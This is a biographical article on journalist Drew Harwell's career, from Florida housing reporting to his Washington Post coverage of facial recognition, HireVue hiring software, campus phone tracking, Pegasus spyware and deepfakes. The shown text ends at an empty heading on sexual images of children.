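# Drew Harwell: a reporter's career covering artificial intelligence, surveillance and online platforms

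## From Florida local news to the Post's AI beat, 2009 to 2017

Drew Harwell is an American journalist who began covering artificial intelligence for The Washington Post in December 2017 and became known for stories on facial recognition, deepfakes and social media companies. His work matters to public understanding of AI because much of it concerns the people companies and governments use the technology on, rather than the laboratories that build it. Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, described his beat as AI and the influence of algorithms on daily life. Its profile page, *Drew Harwell*, lists honors from the 2024 Gerald Loeb Awards and a 2021 George Polk Award that he shared with an international reporting team.

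Harwell spent the first years of his career covering town politics, houses and consumer business. He did not write about facial recognition, deepfakes or generative AI in those years. Facial recognition software turns a photographed face into measurements and searches a database for the closest matches. A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a user's request.

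### Florida

Harwell studied journalism and history at the University of Florida in Gainesville. In his second year, the Scripps Howard Foundation (2007), a media company's charitable arm, named him one of nine winners of its Roy W. Howard National Collegiate Reporting Competition. The foundation judged entrants on their published work and an essay about their interest in international affairs, and the prize was a 13-day study trip to Japan and South Korea. He had already reported for several Florida newspapers, including his hometown daily, the St. Petersburg Times. *Drew Harwell*, his author page at the student newspaper The Independent Florida Alligator, lists two stories about the Iraq war, one on veterans who had come to oppose it and one on how former troops and enlisted students at the university reacted to a plan to halt withdrawals.

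He joined the St. Petersburg Times in 2009. According to Talking Biz News, a site that follows business journalists' careers, he first covered the small city of Dunedin and surrounding Pinellas County, then the people and politics of Clearwater, and then real estate. During this time, the newspaper changed its name to the Tampa Bay Times.

The real estate job put him in one of the regions that the American housing crash had hit hardest. In early 2013, Tampa home prices were still nearly 50% below their peak, many families no longer had the credit to get a mortgage, and Wall Street firms had begun buying ordinary suburban houses to rent out. Harwell reported in *Blackstone Buys Thousands of Tampa Bay Homes* that the private equity firm Blackstone had spent $150 million on 1,000 local houses in six months. The "thousands" in the title include purchases by rivals such as American Homes 4 Rent,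 which had spent $80 million on 500 houses. Local renters had signed more than 16,000 leases for single-family homes and condos in the year before the story, up from about 2,000 in 2006.

Some of the buyers worked through shell companies and asked local agents to sign confidentiality agreements, so the newspaper had to assemble its totals from property records, court filings and foreclosure auctions. The records showed that one house in Hudson sold for $60,000 in December and that Blackstone bought it the same day for $99,000.

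In a passage close to the subject he took up five years later, Harwell wrote that "every home becomes a monitored asset, and every renter a revenue stream." The investors entered each house's age, taxes, time spent empty, school district quality and garage capacity into large databases, then calculated to the dollar whether the rent would cover the costs.

He reported both views of the boom. A Blackstone executive argued that the firm often bought the worst house on a street and turned it into one of the best. A Wells Fargo economist saw speculation that would end badly, and a University of Florida real estate scholar thought the firms were gambling on rising prices, since managing thousands of scattered rentals was unlikely to be profitable. About 90 percent of the local houses that Blackstone's subsidiary advertised online cost more than the area's average rent of $1,200 a month. Eleven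 years later, the same newspaper returned to corporate landlords in a seven-story series. *Buying Up the Bay* (Simonton and Liebson, 2024) covered the rise in corporate homeownership across the region and the state.

### The financial desk

In 2014 Harwell moved to The Washington Post, which Amazon founder Jeff Bezos had bought the year before. He was a general-assignment reporter on the financial desk, with no fixed industry to cover. In his best-known stories from this period, he examined what the companies behind familiar products were not telling their customers.

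In January 2015 Harwell wrote about how carmakers were enhancing the sound of their engines. Newer engines burned less fuel and made less noise, and manufacturers feared that buyers would think quieter engines were less powerful. The story, reprinted in Maine's Press Herald, described several ways of putting the noise back. Porsche used tubes to carry more engine sound into the cabin. Ford amplified the 2015 Mustang EcoBoost's engine through the car's speakers, after asking members of Mustang fan clubs which processed version they liked best. Volkswagen played sound files through a speaker shaped roughly like a hockey puck. BMW played a recording of its motors through the stereo and changed the sample with the engine's load and power.

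Harwell tried several times to speak to Ford's sound engineers about the F-150, America's best-selling truck, whose six-cylinder model also plays an engine note through the speakers. Ford refused, but sent a written statement about the Mustang. The story criticized carmakers for concealing the artificial sound, and an analyst at the car-pricing company Kelley Blue Book said those that wanted to use it should tell their customers. The story accepted artificial sound in electric cars, which are quiet enough to endanger blind and inattentive pedestrians. Federal officials were then preparing rules to make those cars audible.

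Smithsonian Magazine's *Impressed by a Big Truck's Beefy Rev?* credited Harwell with revealing an industry secret. That is a little generous, since car magazines had explained the technique in 2012. Harwell explained it to people who do not read car magazines, and focused on whether it was honest.

His story on Walt Disney World that June drew a more serious objection. *Disney parks price out the middle class* (Harwell, 2015) used the theme park to illustrate growing inequality in America. Adult admission cost $3.50 in 1971. Disney had since raised the price 41 times, nearly doubling it over the latest decade, and in 2015 a one-day ticket to the Magic Kingdom cost $105. Visitors could also buy a $115 steak or rent a bungalow from $2,100 a night. The average household income of Orlando's tourists had peaked in recent years at about $93,000, more than $20,000 above the national figure he compared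 it with. Disney replied that it kept adding attractions and that many guests chose multi-day tickets or annual passes, which cost less per visit.

*Mouse moves*, an article in the business magazine Florida Trend, added figures to that reply. In 1971, visitors paid for rides separately from the $3.50 ticket (about $21 in 2015 money). One-day tickets had since become a minority of Disney World's sales, and a five-day ticket cost $315, or $63 a day. Disney had built only cheaper hotels since 2001, and the share of its rooms in the value and moderate classes had risen from about 55 percent to about 80 percent in twenty years.

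These points seriously weaken the comparison with 1971, when the ticket price covered only admission to the park, because the later price also included all the rides. They weaken the rest of the story less, since the increase over the latest decade does not depend on the old ride tickets, and Florida Trend agreed that steep price increases had helped fuel Disney's profits. But the price of a one-day ticket was not enough by itself to support the claim "priced out".

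### Sterling Jewelers

His most important business investigation, published on February 27, 2017, examined a legal case against Sterling Jewelers, the company behind the American chains Kay and Jared. About a dozen women began the case in 2008 over pay and promotion, and by 2017 it covered 69,000 current and former employees. It had proceeded almost out of public view. Sterling required its workers to give up the right to sue over employment disputes and use arbitration instead, a private procedure in which a paid arbitrator replaces the judge and the parties can keep the file closed.

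The file included sworn statements from about 250 women and men. According to the version in the Press Herald, they alleged that through the late 1990s and 2000s managers had groped and demeaned female employees and pressed them for sex in return for better jobs or protection. Several of the worst accounts concerned mandatory annual managers' meetings. Some women said the company fired them after they complained.

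The Post had been asking for these statements since 2015. The employees' lawyers also wanted them released, and the two sides eventually agreed that the lawyers could publish them if they concealed the names of the accused. More than 1,300 pages came out on a Sunday evening, and the story ran the next day. However, a memorandum that the employees' lawyers had filed in 2013 identified several top executives among the accused, including the man who had since become chief executive of Sterling's parent company, Signet. He did not respond to requests for comment. Harwell also interviewed former employees, who described what had happened to them.

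Sterling said that it had investigated the allegations and found that the facts did not support them. National Jeweler's *Unsealed Documents Paint Troubling Portrait of Sterling* (2017) reported the company's other objections, which were that the statements involved a very small number of people, that many of the events were decades old, and that the arbitration included no claim of sexual harassment, only of discrimination in pay and promotion. The last point is correct, and Harwell wrote in his story that not all of the 69,000 alleged sexual misconduct. No witness had yet testified before the arbitrator, so the statements were sworn but untested. But the arbitrator wrote in a 2015 decision, which Harwell quoted, that Sterling had mostly not tried to refute the evidence and had instead argued that it was inadmissible and irrelevant.

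The effect on Signet was immediate, with its shares down 12 percent on the Tuesday even after it had issued a rebuttal (Fortune, 2017). In *Why the Kay and Jared jewelry sexual harassment allegations are unfolding outside*, broadcast that day on the radio program Marketplace, Brancaccio (2017) asked Harwell about the arbitration. Harwell answered that a public lawsuit would have been far more transparent, and that the employees had signed away their right to one.

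### The Trump businesses

From early 2016 Harwell spent much of his time on Donald Trump, first as a businessman running for president and then as a president who still owned a business. Harwell (2016), in *As its stock collapsed, Trump's firm gave him huge bonuses*, went back to Trump Hotels and Casino Resorts, the first company in which Trump had sold shares to the public. It fell to a penny stock and filed for bankruptcy in less than a decade, while other casino companies soared. Small shareholders lost millions of dollars, and Trump took bonuses and the use of a jet at the company's expense. (Years later Harwell would cover another public company of Trump's, the one behind his social network.)

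He also contributed chapters to *Trump Revealed*, a biography published that August. Its named authors are Michael Kranish and Marc Fisher (2016), both of the Post, but two dozen reporters worked on the book, which draws on twenty hours of interviews with Trump.

After the election, Harwell joined a Post team set up to look for conflicts between Trump's presidency and his family's business. One of the team's early stories, which Political Wire's *Eric Trump's Trip Cost Taxpayers $100K* (2017) picked up on February 3, covered Eric Trump's trip to Uruguay, where he had promoted a Trump-branded apartment tower shortly before his father's inauguration. The full text in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Eric Trump's business trip cost taxpayers $97,830* shows that the reporters based the figure on purchasing orders for $88,320 in hotel rooms for the Secret Service, which guards the president's family,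 and $9,510 in rooms for embassy staff. The agencies would not reveal the hotel's name, the number of rooms or the length of the stay.

The figure is solid, but what it proves is debatable. A president's children receive protection wherever they go, and one ethics lawyer quoted in the story called it a worthwhile expense, even though he was suing Trump at the time. He worried instead that foreign partners might see the agents' presence as official backing for the Trump brand. *Eric Trump's 2019 business trip to Uruguay cost taxpayers $80k*, by the Washington ethics watchdog CREW, used the figure as a point of comparison for a later visit.

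In July 2017, Gold, Harwell and colleagues reported that Ivanka Trump's fashion label relied entirely on foreign factories, in contrast to her father's presidential slogan, "buy American and hire American." American customs logs and international shipping records showed more than 2,000 shipments of her products into the country since 2010. The reporters used the records to trace individual shipments to specific factories. A batch of knit dresses, which sold for as much as $138, reached Newark two days before the inauguration from a factory in Subang, Indonesia. A sewing-machine operator there told the Post that she earned the equivalent of $173 a month.

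The tracing ended at the factories in Bangladesh, which the records did not identify and neither the label nor its supplier would name. The label's president responded that the brand was small and young and that large-scale production in the United States was not currently possible. Industry experts partly supported her, since about 97 percent of the clothes and shoes Americans buy come from abroad. But the reporting found that many competitors inspected their foreign factories, while the Trump label left inspections to its suppliers.

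### The December 2017 memo

On December 11, 2017, David Cho and Zachary Goldfarb, two editors on the Post's business desk, announced that Harwell would cover how AI and big data (the analysis of very large sets of records) were changing American business and society. Their memo, printed in full in Roush (2017), *Washington Post taps Harwell to cover AI and big data*, described three kinds of work. Harwell would explain new technology, including companies' race to collect "our faces, voices and body sizes," its consequences for privacy, and how robots were learning to read. He would do accountability reporting on the hidden biases of algorithms that decided who won and lost in the new economy. He would also cover AI's spread into fashion, food, entertainment and childhood.

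This was a business editor's view of the subject, and it predicted his later work fairly well. Face scanning and biased algorithms did become central to that work, but Cho and Goldfarb did not mention police, immigration authorities, deepfakes or generative AI.

They gave no explicit reason for choosing Harwell, and none of the earlier stories they listed was about AI, but the list suggests why he suited the job. A company's algorithm is usually closed to outsiders, as Sterling's arbitration was, so a reporter who wants to know what it does has to find records that someone else holds or people it has affected. Harwell had done this with foreclosure auctions, hotel bills and shipping logs. He also had practice with companies that would not discuss how a product worked, though he still had to learn the technology.

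Harwell continued some work from his old beat after starting the new one. In July 2018 he and Fahrenthold reported on Secret Service documents that the Post had obtained through a public-records request. Agents had spent $49,500 on a two-day trip to Vancouver in February 2017, when three of Trump's children attended the opening of a Trump hotel. More than $20,000 of government money had gone to the hotel.

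That October the Post advertised for another AI reporter, based in San Francisco, to cover how a few technology giants used AI and algorithms to shape what people buy, read and believe. The advertisement, reproduced in *Washington Post seeks an artificial intelligence/algorithm reporter* (Roush, 2018), made Google the main focus and promised vigorous coverage of four other companies, including Bezos's Amazon.

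## Reporting on facial recognition and surveillance, 2018 to 2022

*FBI, ICE use driver's license photos without owners' knowledge or consent* (Harwell, 2019), published on July 7, 2019, best shows how Harwell covered facial recognition. He reported that the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants who are in the country illegally, were searching states' collections of driver's license photos for people they wanted to identify. The collections include most of a state's residents, and most of those people have never been charged with a crime.

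### The driver's license searches

Researchers at Georgetown University's law school gave the documents to the Post. They had used public-records requests to obtain thousands of search requests, emails and internal papers from federal agencies and from Utah, Vermont and Washington state. Georgetown Law's *Center on Privacy & Technology* (2019) credits two of its researchers, Clare Garvie and Harrison Rudolph, and notes that The New York Times ran its own story about ICE's searches on the same day. Harwell interpreted the documents and questioned agencies and lawmakers about them.

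To start a search, an agent emailed a picture of the person they were looking for, called a "probe photo" in the emails, to an official at the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driver's licenses. The official searched the license photos with the state's facial recognition software and sent back the details of any possible matches. Some agents backed the request with a subpoena or court order, but many sent only the email. Agents used the searches to look for suspects in crimes as minor as petty theft, and the states also offered the searches for identifying witnesses, victims, dead bodies and bystanders.

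Utah's records show the scale of the searches most clearly. Outside law enforcement agencies requested nearly 2,000 searches of the state's database between 2015 and 2017, including more than 1,000 by the FBI and ICE. The log lists a "possible match" for dozens of those searches. According to Georgetown Law, Utah ran 22 searches for the FBI and 15 for ICE on one day in July 2016. According to a state guide for officers, the database held more than 5 million license and identity card photos, about 2 million more than Utah's population.

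Vermont's DMV had already stopped running face searches. In 2017 a local chapter of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that the department was running them despite a state law against the use of biometric identifiers, meaning body measurements that identify a person. Before then, Vermont officials had run searches for ICE. Agencies requested searches on people accused of overstaying visas, giving false information or shoplifting, and in at least one case on a person connected with a "suspicious circumstance." When a town police officer asked for help with a theft in 2014, a DMV official forwarded the email to a colleague and joked about playing a television crime show for him.

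Accounts differ on whether Washington state complied with ICE's requests. Its licensing department told Harwell that it used the software to detect fraud and let law enforcement use it only under a court order. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE reportedly mines state driver's license databases using facial recognition* describes ICE's demands as administrative subpoenas, which an agency issues without a judge, and lists only Utah and Vermont as having complied. But Georgetown's researchers, who had the documents, wrote that all three states had complied and that Washington had since ended the practice.

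All three states let undocumented immigrants get a license or driving permit, but applicants had to give the state a photograph, which ICE could then search. Garvie called this "an insane breach of trust." Rudolph pointed out that none of the three states warned applicants about the searches, which covered every driver in the state and so could also falsely match a citizen.

Neither Congress nor the state legislatures had passed a law setting up such a system. Jake Laperruque, a lawyer at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said in a radio interview carried by KUNC (2019) that the searches were still legal, because only a couple of states limited the technology at all. Of the three states, only Vermont did. Elsewhere, 21 states and the District of Columbia had agreed to let federal agencies such as the FBI scan license photos, on conditions such as a link to a criminal investigation.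 Critics objected that officials had made these arrangements among themselves. Jim Jordan, the senior Republican on the House Oversight Committee, had complained at a hearing that "no elected officials voted for that to happen." The committee's Democratic chairman, Elijah Cummings, told the Post that such access often happened "in the shadows."

ICE would not discuss its methods. The FBI referred Harwell to testimony in which one of its officials had called the technology critical to the country's security and freedoms. The bureau had also said that a match is only a lead, which agents must confirm before they arrest anyone. That is a reasonable defense if agents follow the rule, but the Utah log does not record whether any case ended in an arrest or conviction, so it cannot show how useful the searches were or how often they went wrong. The FBI said its system found the right person 86 percent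 of the time when it produced a list of 50 possible matches. That figure is little help either, because even a successful list contains 49 wrong people and the FBI had not tested the shorter lists that are closer to normal use.

The FBI's searches were already public knowledge before July 2019. Congress's auditors had reported the month before that the bureau had logged more than 390,000 face searches since 2011, across federal and local databases that included license photos. The news about ICE was new, and Axios' *ICE uses driver's license photos for facial recognition searches* (2019) repeated the Times's description of it as the first known case of the agency scanning state license databases. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists a later report that ICE had used Maryland's license database nearly 100 times since 2018 without state or court approval, and a 2021 investigation by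 the Center for Public Integrity found that at least seven states had shared immigrants' personal information with ICE since January 2020.

### ICE's face searches in 2025 and 2026

ICE began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify in May 2025, according to an inventory of AI systems kept by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Agents can now search for a face without emailing anyone. An agent points the phone at a person, and the app sends the image to matching software run by Customs and Border Protection, another DHS agency. The agent gets back possible matches with biographical details, including whether the person is under an order to leave the country. The app searches a database of 1.2 billion images, according to federal records cited in Bloomberg News's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), nearly twice the 641 million photos that the FBI's searches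 could reach in 2019.

404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* quotes a DHS document under which people cannot decline a scan by the app, Mobile Fortify, and the government keeps the photo for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen. In *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces to Verify*, Cox (2026) noted that the app has made mistakes and that agents have used it on American citizens. Cox also obtained an internal document describing a second app, which ICE planned to offer to potentially more than a thousand local law enforcement agencies. In an opinion article, *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) wrote that Mobile Fortify was integral to the whole campaign in Minnesota, where DHS sent thousands of agents in early 2026.

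It is less clear whether ICE still searches license photos. In a November 2025 letter to state governors, published by Senator Wyden's office, members of Congress wrote that 41 states were sharing license photos through Nlets, a nonprofit network that carries data between law enforcement agencies. Mobile Fortify could reportedly draw on Nlets, but the lawmakers did not know whether ICE was using the license photos for facial recognition. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which cited the letter, ICE and its investigative branch made about 900,000 queries for state driver data through the network in the year to October 2025. These were requests for license and registration records, and the count does not show how many, if any, led to a face search. In June 2026 Biometric Update, a trade publication, described a report that another ICE system, RAVEn, could compare faces with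 driver's license records.

Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota and New York had blocked ICE's access to their driver data by early November 2025, and Washington did so after talking to the people who wrote the letter, according to Senator Wyden's office. In the other states, ICE could still look up drivers itself, without a warrant.

### HireVue's scoring of job applicants

Harwell's next major story on face scanning, *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (2019), examined HireVue, a Utah company whose software had by then assessed more than a million job applicants for over 100 employers, including Hilton and Unilever. Unlike the drivers in the earlier story, who had no way of knowing that a computer had compared their faces with a suspect's, the applicants knew that software was assessing them, but they could not find out the results.

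HireVue's executives explained the method to Harwell. The employer first had current employees in the job, from the best performers to the worst, take the assessment. The software compared their recorded answers with measures of their work, such as sales or how quickly they resolved customers' calls, to find what distinguished the good employees. An applicant then answered about half a dozen questions on camera over 30 minutes, which could yield up to 500,000 data points. Facial movements could make up 29 percent of the score, and the applicant's words and tone of voice made up the rest. The software placed the applicant in a high, medium or low tier. Employers could still choose applicants from the bottom tier, but several told the Post that they concentrated on the top.

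With this design, a company risks hiring people who look and sound like its current employees. Critics also doubted that a face reveals what HireVue was trying to measure. A recent review of more than 1,000 papers on facial expression and emotion, led by the neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, found that software had become good at detecting a movement, such as a frown, but was still poor at determining what it meant. People scowl when they are angry, Barrett said, but also when they are concentrating or have gas.

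HireVue's chief technology officer, Loren Larsen, replied that human recruiters were worse, because they rejected people over their shoes or looks and nobody could inspect their reasoning. He said the company tested its algorithms for discrimination and had trained them on faces from many countries. Among HireVue's customers, Hilton had cut its average hiring time from six weeks to five days, and Unilever credited the system with saving about $1 million a year and increasing its "diversity hires" by about 16 percent.

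These figures came from HireVue's customers, and they are better evidence about cost than about whether the system picked good workers. Harwell also had no evidence that it picked bad ones. He spoke to roughly a dozen people who had taken the test, and many found it alienating, including some who got the job. None of them could know whether the software had treated them unfairly, because HireVue did not give applicants their scores. At the time, the company also declined to allow an independent audit of the system. The article needed one significant correction because Goldman Sachs, which used only HireVue's video interviews, had wrongly told the Post that it used the automated assessments.

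Two weeks after the story first appeared, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue. The Post covered the filing in *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019). HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, and announced the change in January 2021.

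The company and its critics explain the decision differently. In *Industry leadership*, HireVue's announcement, Zuloaga (2021) attributed it to internal research finding that software had become much better at analyzing language and that adding facial data no longer improved the predictions much. EPIC (2021) linked the change to its complaint and quoted the company's admission that the technology "wasn't worth the concern." Both explanations could be true. HireVue's research weakened the case for the part of the system that Barrett had criticized, though it did not show that the rest was unsound. An outside auditor, ORCAA, examined one of the company's assessments for early-career applicants and concluded that it worked as advertised on fairness and bias.

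The software continued to analyze speech, and in March 2025 the ACLU (2025) filed a complaint over this for a deaf woman who had applied for promotion at the software company Intuit. It alleged that HireVue's system was unlikely to recognize a deaf applicant's speech accurately, and so likely to score her lower. Three applicants also sued HireVue in Illinois over its collection of face and voice data. They dropped the case in January 2026, two months after a judge refused to dismiss it (Bloomberg Law, *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection*, 2026).

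### Colleges that track students

In December 2019 Harwell reported on universities that were tracking students around campus through their phones. The story, which the Anchorage Daily News (2019) printed in full, focused on two companies. SpotterEDU, which worked with nearly 40 schools, hid Bluetooth beacons (short-range radio transmitters) in classrooms. When a student walked in, an app on the student's phone detected the beacon and recorded the time. Schools gave the company each student's schedule, so the system could email a professor if someone was absent or more than two minutes late. Some professors used the results in grades.

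Degree Analytics tracked about 200,000 students at 19 schools without an app, using their phones' connections to campus Wi-Fi. Its software put students into groups, such as full-time freshmen, and compared each student's movements with what was normal for the group. It then calculated a risk score from factors such as time spent at the gym or in community centers. The company's founder, Aaron Benz, said the system had flagged a student because she left her dormitory only to eat, and the university sent an adviser to knock on her door.

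Benz offered this as a success, and it may have been one, but it was a single case chosen by the man selling the product. Technical experts told Harwell that such systems were largely untested. The evidence on attendance was a little stronger. A Syracuse professor said more than 90 percent of his students now came to class, because "they know I'm watching." But an athlete at Temple University said SpotterEDU had marked him absent while he was sitting in the lecture, and that staff believed the data over him. The company said schools could correct errors case by case.

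Companies and universities both argued that students had consented. Benz said very few used the opt-out on the Wi-Fi login page. But at Virginia Commonwealth University, students spread the opt-out link on social media, and about half of those eligible used it. Benz blamed misunderstanding, but a simpler explanation is that few people opt out of something they have not noticed. Harwell took that view in an NPR interview, WVTF's *How Colleges Are Using Tech To Keep Track Of Students* (2019), calling students' ignorance of the tracking one of his most concerning findings.

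Emails released under public-records requests let Harwell compare how the companies and their customers described the systems. SpotterEDU's chief, Rick Carter, preferred to say students were "monitored" rather than "tracked." But a University of North Carolina athletics official had written that the system would help "track more team members, in more places, more accurately." According to FIRE's *Is student privacy a worthy sacrifice for better attendance rates?*, the University of Missouri, which had used SpotterEDU for its athletes for four years, later included new students in a pilot of the app.

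### Huawei's test of a "Uyghur alert"

The systems in Harwell's American stories could harm some groups unintentionally. In December 2020, he and his Post colleague Eva Dou reported on software designed to single out Uyghurs (Harwell and Dou, 2020). The Chinese government has detained large numbers of this mostly Muslim minority in the western region of Xinjiang.

IPVM, a publication that covers the video surveillance industry, had found the document behind the story through Google, on Huawei's European website, where it was publicly accessible. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes it as a confidential test report from January 2018. Huawei, China's largest technology company, had supplied the cameras, servers and cloud system, and Megvii, another Chinese company, had supplied the facial recognition software. The testers checked dozens of functions and recorded passes for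 a "Uyghur alert" and for detecting a person's ethnicity.

Huawei deleted the document after IPVM asked about it. The company said that this was "simply a test" with no real-world use, and that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. Megvii said that its products were not designed to target ethnic groups, but would not discuss the report on the record. The report contains no evidence that police used this system, so it does not contradict Huawei's claim of no real-world use. Huawei's denial that it developed or sold such systems is harder to accept, because the alert was on a list of basic functions that the company had checked. Later that month, Dou and Harwell reported that Huawei had worked on several other surveillance products that their promoters said could identify ethnicity.

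In response to the first story, the French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship deal with Huawei within days, and the communications chief of Huawei's Danish business soon resigned. China's foreign ministry called the report slander.

### The Pegasus Project

In July 2021 Harwell took part in a much larger investigation, which again relied on a document that others had obtained. Forbidden Stories, a journalism nonprofit in Paris, and the human rights group Amnesty International had gained access to a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers and shared it with about 80 journalists at 17 news organizations, including the Post. The reporters concluded that the numbers were concentrated in countries whose governments were clients of NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware called Pegasus. Once secretly installed on a phone, Pegasus can track the owner, copy messages and photos,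 and switch on the microphone. In some cases it can be installed without the owner touching a link.

A number on the list did not prove that anyone had hacked the phone, or even tried to. Amnesty's technicians had to examine the phone itself to find out, and they were able to examine 67. They found signs of a successful infection on 23 and of an attempt on 14. The tests on the other 30 were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone. The 67 were not a random sample, so the results do not show what share of the 50,000 phones on the list were attacked by governments.

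NSO said the list was unrelated to the company and was not a list of Pegasus targets. It suggested that the numbers might have come from a commercial service that checks whether phones are connected to a network. It also said it sold only to vetted governments for use against terrorism and serious crime, did not operate the software for them, and would investigate credible claims of misuse. The best evidence against the first claim is that on some of the infected phones, Pegasus activity began within seconds of the time recorded beside the number on the list. This links at least part of the list to the spyware, though who compiled the list and why remain unknown.

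The project won the team its George Polk Award, an American journalism prize. Harwell's bylined work was a small part of the project. Dana Priest, Craig Timberg and Souad Mekhennet wrote the Post's main story. Harwell was one of four reporters on an article about the presidents, prime ministers and king whose numbers were on the list, including Emmanuel Macron of France. None of those leaders provided a phone for testing, so the reporters could establish only that their numbers were on the list.

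He wrote another story alone, about Princess Latifa, a daughter of Dubai's ruler. She fled the emirate in February 2018, and armed men seized her from a yacht in the Indian Ocean about a week later. Her number and those of several friends appeared on the list around the time of the escape. This suggests someone was trying to find her through the phones, but without her phone nobody could show that Pegasus had helped. The evidence is firmer for Princess Haya, the ruler's former wife, whose number was also on the list. In October 2021 the High Court in London published its finding that his agents had probably used Pegasus to hack her phone and those of five people close to her, including two of her lawyers.

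## Reporting on deepfakes and generative AI, and his views on both, 2018 to 2026

Harwell began writing about deepfakes in his first year on the AI beat. Making one took some skill then, and the victim was often a woman someone wanted to humiliate. By 2025 anyone could produce a lifelike video by typing a sentence, and he was writing about people who made dozens a week for money.

### Fake pornography

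In December 2018 Harwell reported that users of anonymous forums were putting women's faces into pornographic videos without their consent. The first targets were actresses, but a growing number of the videos showed women the users described as coworkers, classmates and friends. Several people who made videos on request told him the going rate was about $20. The full text is in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019).

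The maker collected hundreds of pictures of the woman's face, a "faceset," and picked a sex scene with another woman, the "donor body." Free software, much of it based on Google's AI library, then found matching expressions and replaced the other woman's face throughout the video.

Harwell's best evidence was a request on a deepfake site, where a user had posted 491 photos of a woman in her 40s, many from her Facebook account, and offered to pay for good work. The site's creators delivered a video in two days. Harwell identified the woman through a reverse-image search and interviewed her. She wanted to take legal action, but the requester's posts and account had disappeared. The video had only about 400 views, against more than 1.5 million for one fake of the actress Scarlett Johansson, but the woman feared that her family or coworkers would see it.

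Rana Ayyub was a well-known investigative journalist in India. Thousands of people shared a fake sex video of her, sometimes with rape threats or her home address. She said police officers smiled as they watched it and refused to file a report.

That September, Google had begun letting people ask it to block such videos from search results. It told the Post that restricting its AI tools could hold back developers who used them well. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who specializes in detecting manipulated images, compared this attitude to releasing a virus to see what the public would do with it. Reddit and Pornhub had banned the videos, but other sites accepted them.

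In the story, Harwell could not say how many women had been targeted, and legal experts told him that the videos might be protected speech. American law became clearer in May 2025 with the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes. In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney announced that his office had seized twelve websites carrying AI-generated images of this kind.

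### The race to detect fakes

Six months later, in *Top AI researchers race to detect ‘deepfake’ videos*, Harwell (2019) asked researchers whether anyone could reliably spot a deepfake before the 2020 presidential election, and they said no. "We are outgunned," Farid told him, estimating from impression rather than a count that 100 people worked on making synthetic video for every one who worked on detecting it. The story said fewer people worked on detection because it makes no money. Much of the funding for detection came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

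Detection methods kept failing because deepfake creators adapted to them. Siwei Lyu of the State University of New York at Albany had helped discover that people in many deepfakes did not blink. Two weeks later, a deepfake creator emailed him to say that people in the latest fakes blinked.

Farid's team tried something harder to copy: how a politician's facial and head movements go together, such as how far they tilt their head when they smile. Software learned these habits from hours of genuine footage, and a forger might reproduce the face but still get them wrong. In tests, the team put the faces of Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton and Elizabeth Warren onto their impersonators from the comedy show *Saturday Night Live*, and the software scored well on several kinds of fake. But it needed so much footage that it could protect only prominent people, and a forger who got hold of the software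 could study it. Social media sites also compress videos, which removes many of the clues that detectors use. Nasir Memon of New York University, who had worked on detection for 15 years, said it did not work. Some researchers preferred to have cameras mark genuine footage as they recorded it, but phone makers and websites would have to agree.

Harwell also asked the platforms about an altered video that made Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, seem to slur her words. The video had been made with only simple editing and had more than 3 million views. YouTube took it down. Facebook left it up and said it had no policy requiring posts to be true. Twitter said its users usually corrected falsehoods before they spread far, but could not provide statistics to support this.

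The Pelosi video fits poorly with the story's main argument, because it had caused more trouble in American politics than any deepfake. Harwell acknowledged this, and reported the researchers' view that the most widespread problem was probably real footage with a false caption. He also introduced readers to the "liar's dividend," a term from the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine video can claim it is fake.

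### The "cheerleader mom"

Two years later he covered a case in which something like this may have happened. In March 2021 police in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, accused Raffaela Spone of making deepfakes of girls on her daughter's cheerleading squad and sending them anonymously to damage the girls' reputations. One video showed a girl using a vape pen, and she said on national television that someone had manipulated the video. News organizations around the world, including the Post, reported the accusation.

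Harwell reported the collapse of that accusation after a court hearing in May 2021, in a story that Nemann Law Offices reposted under his sole byline. At the hearing, prosecutors said police could not confirm that anyone had falsified the video, but they continued to accuse Spone of harassment. The Post had been asking prosecutors for the images since March, and they had refused, so the newspaper showed the broadcast version to three forensic experts. The experts considered a deepfake "highly unlikely," partly because the cloud of vapor would have been very difficult to fake, but warned that the copy's poor quality ruled out a firm conclusion.

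A jury convicted Spone of harassment in March 2022, but prosecutors presented no evidence at trial of altered images, and it became clear that the pictures and videos were genuine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Bucks cheerleading mom was found guilty of harassing her daughter’s rivals* (2022). Her lawyer told the jury that the police officer's sworn statement had been false. Futurism reported that the officer had judged the video by eye. Spone later sued for defamation, and Gizmodo listed the Post among the hundreds of American publications that had put her name in headlines.

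Chesney and Citron worried mainly that people would escape responsibility for what they had done by falsely calling real recordings fake. In the Pennsylvania case, the greater harm was to Spone, the supposed forger. She received death threats over videos she had not made, and she could not easily disprove the charge because neither she nor her lawyer had seen the alleged deepfakes. A teenager's denial was plausible because people had heard of deepfakes, a police officer accepted it without a forensic test, and reporters accepted the officer's word. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Harwell that the coverage had exaggerated how easy such attacks were. Harwell's story listed the Post among the news organizations that had featured the case.

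### Sexual images of children

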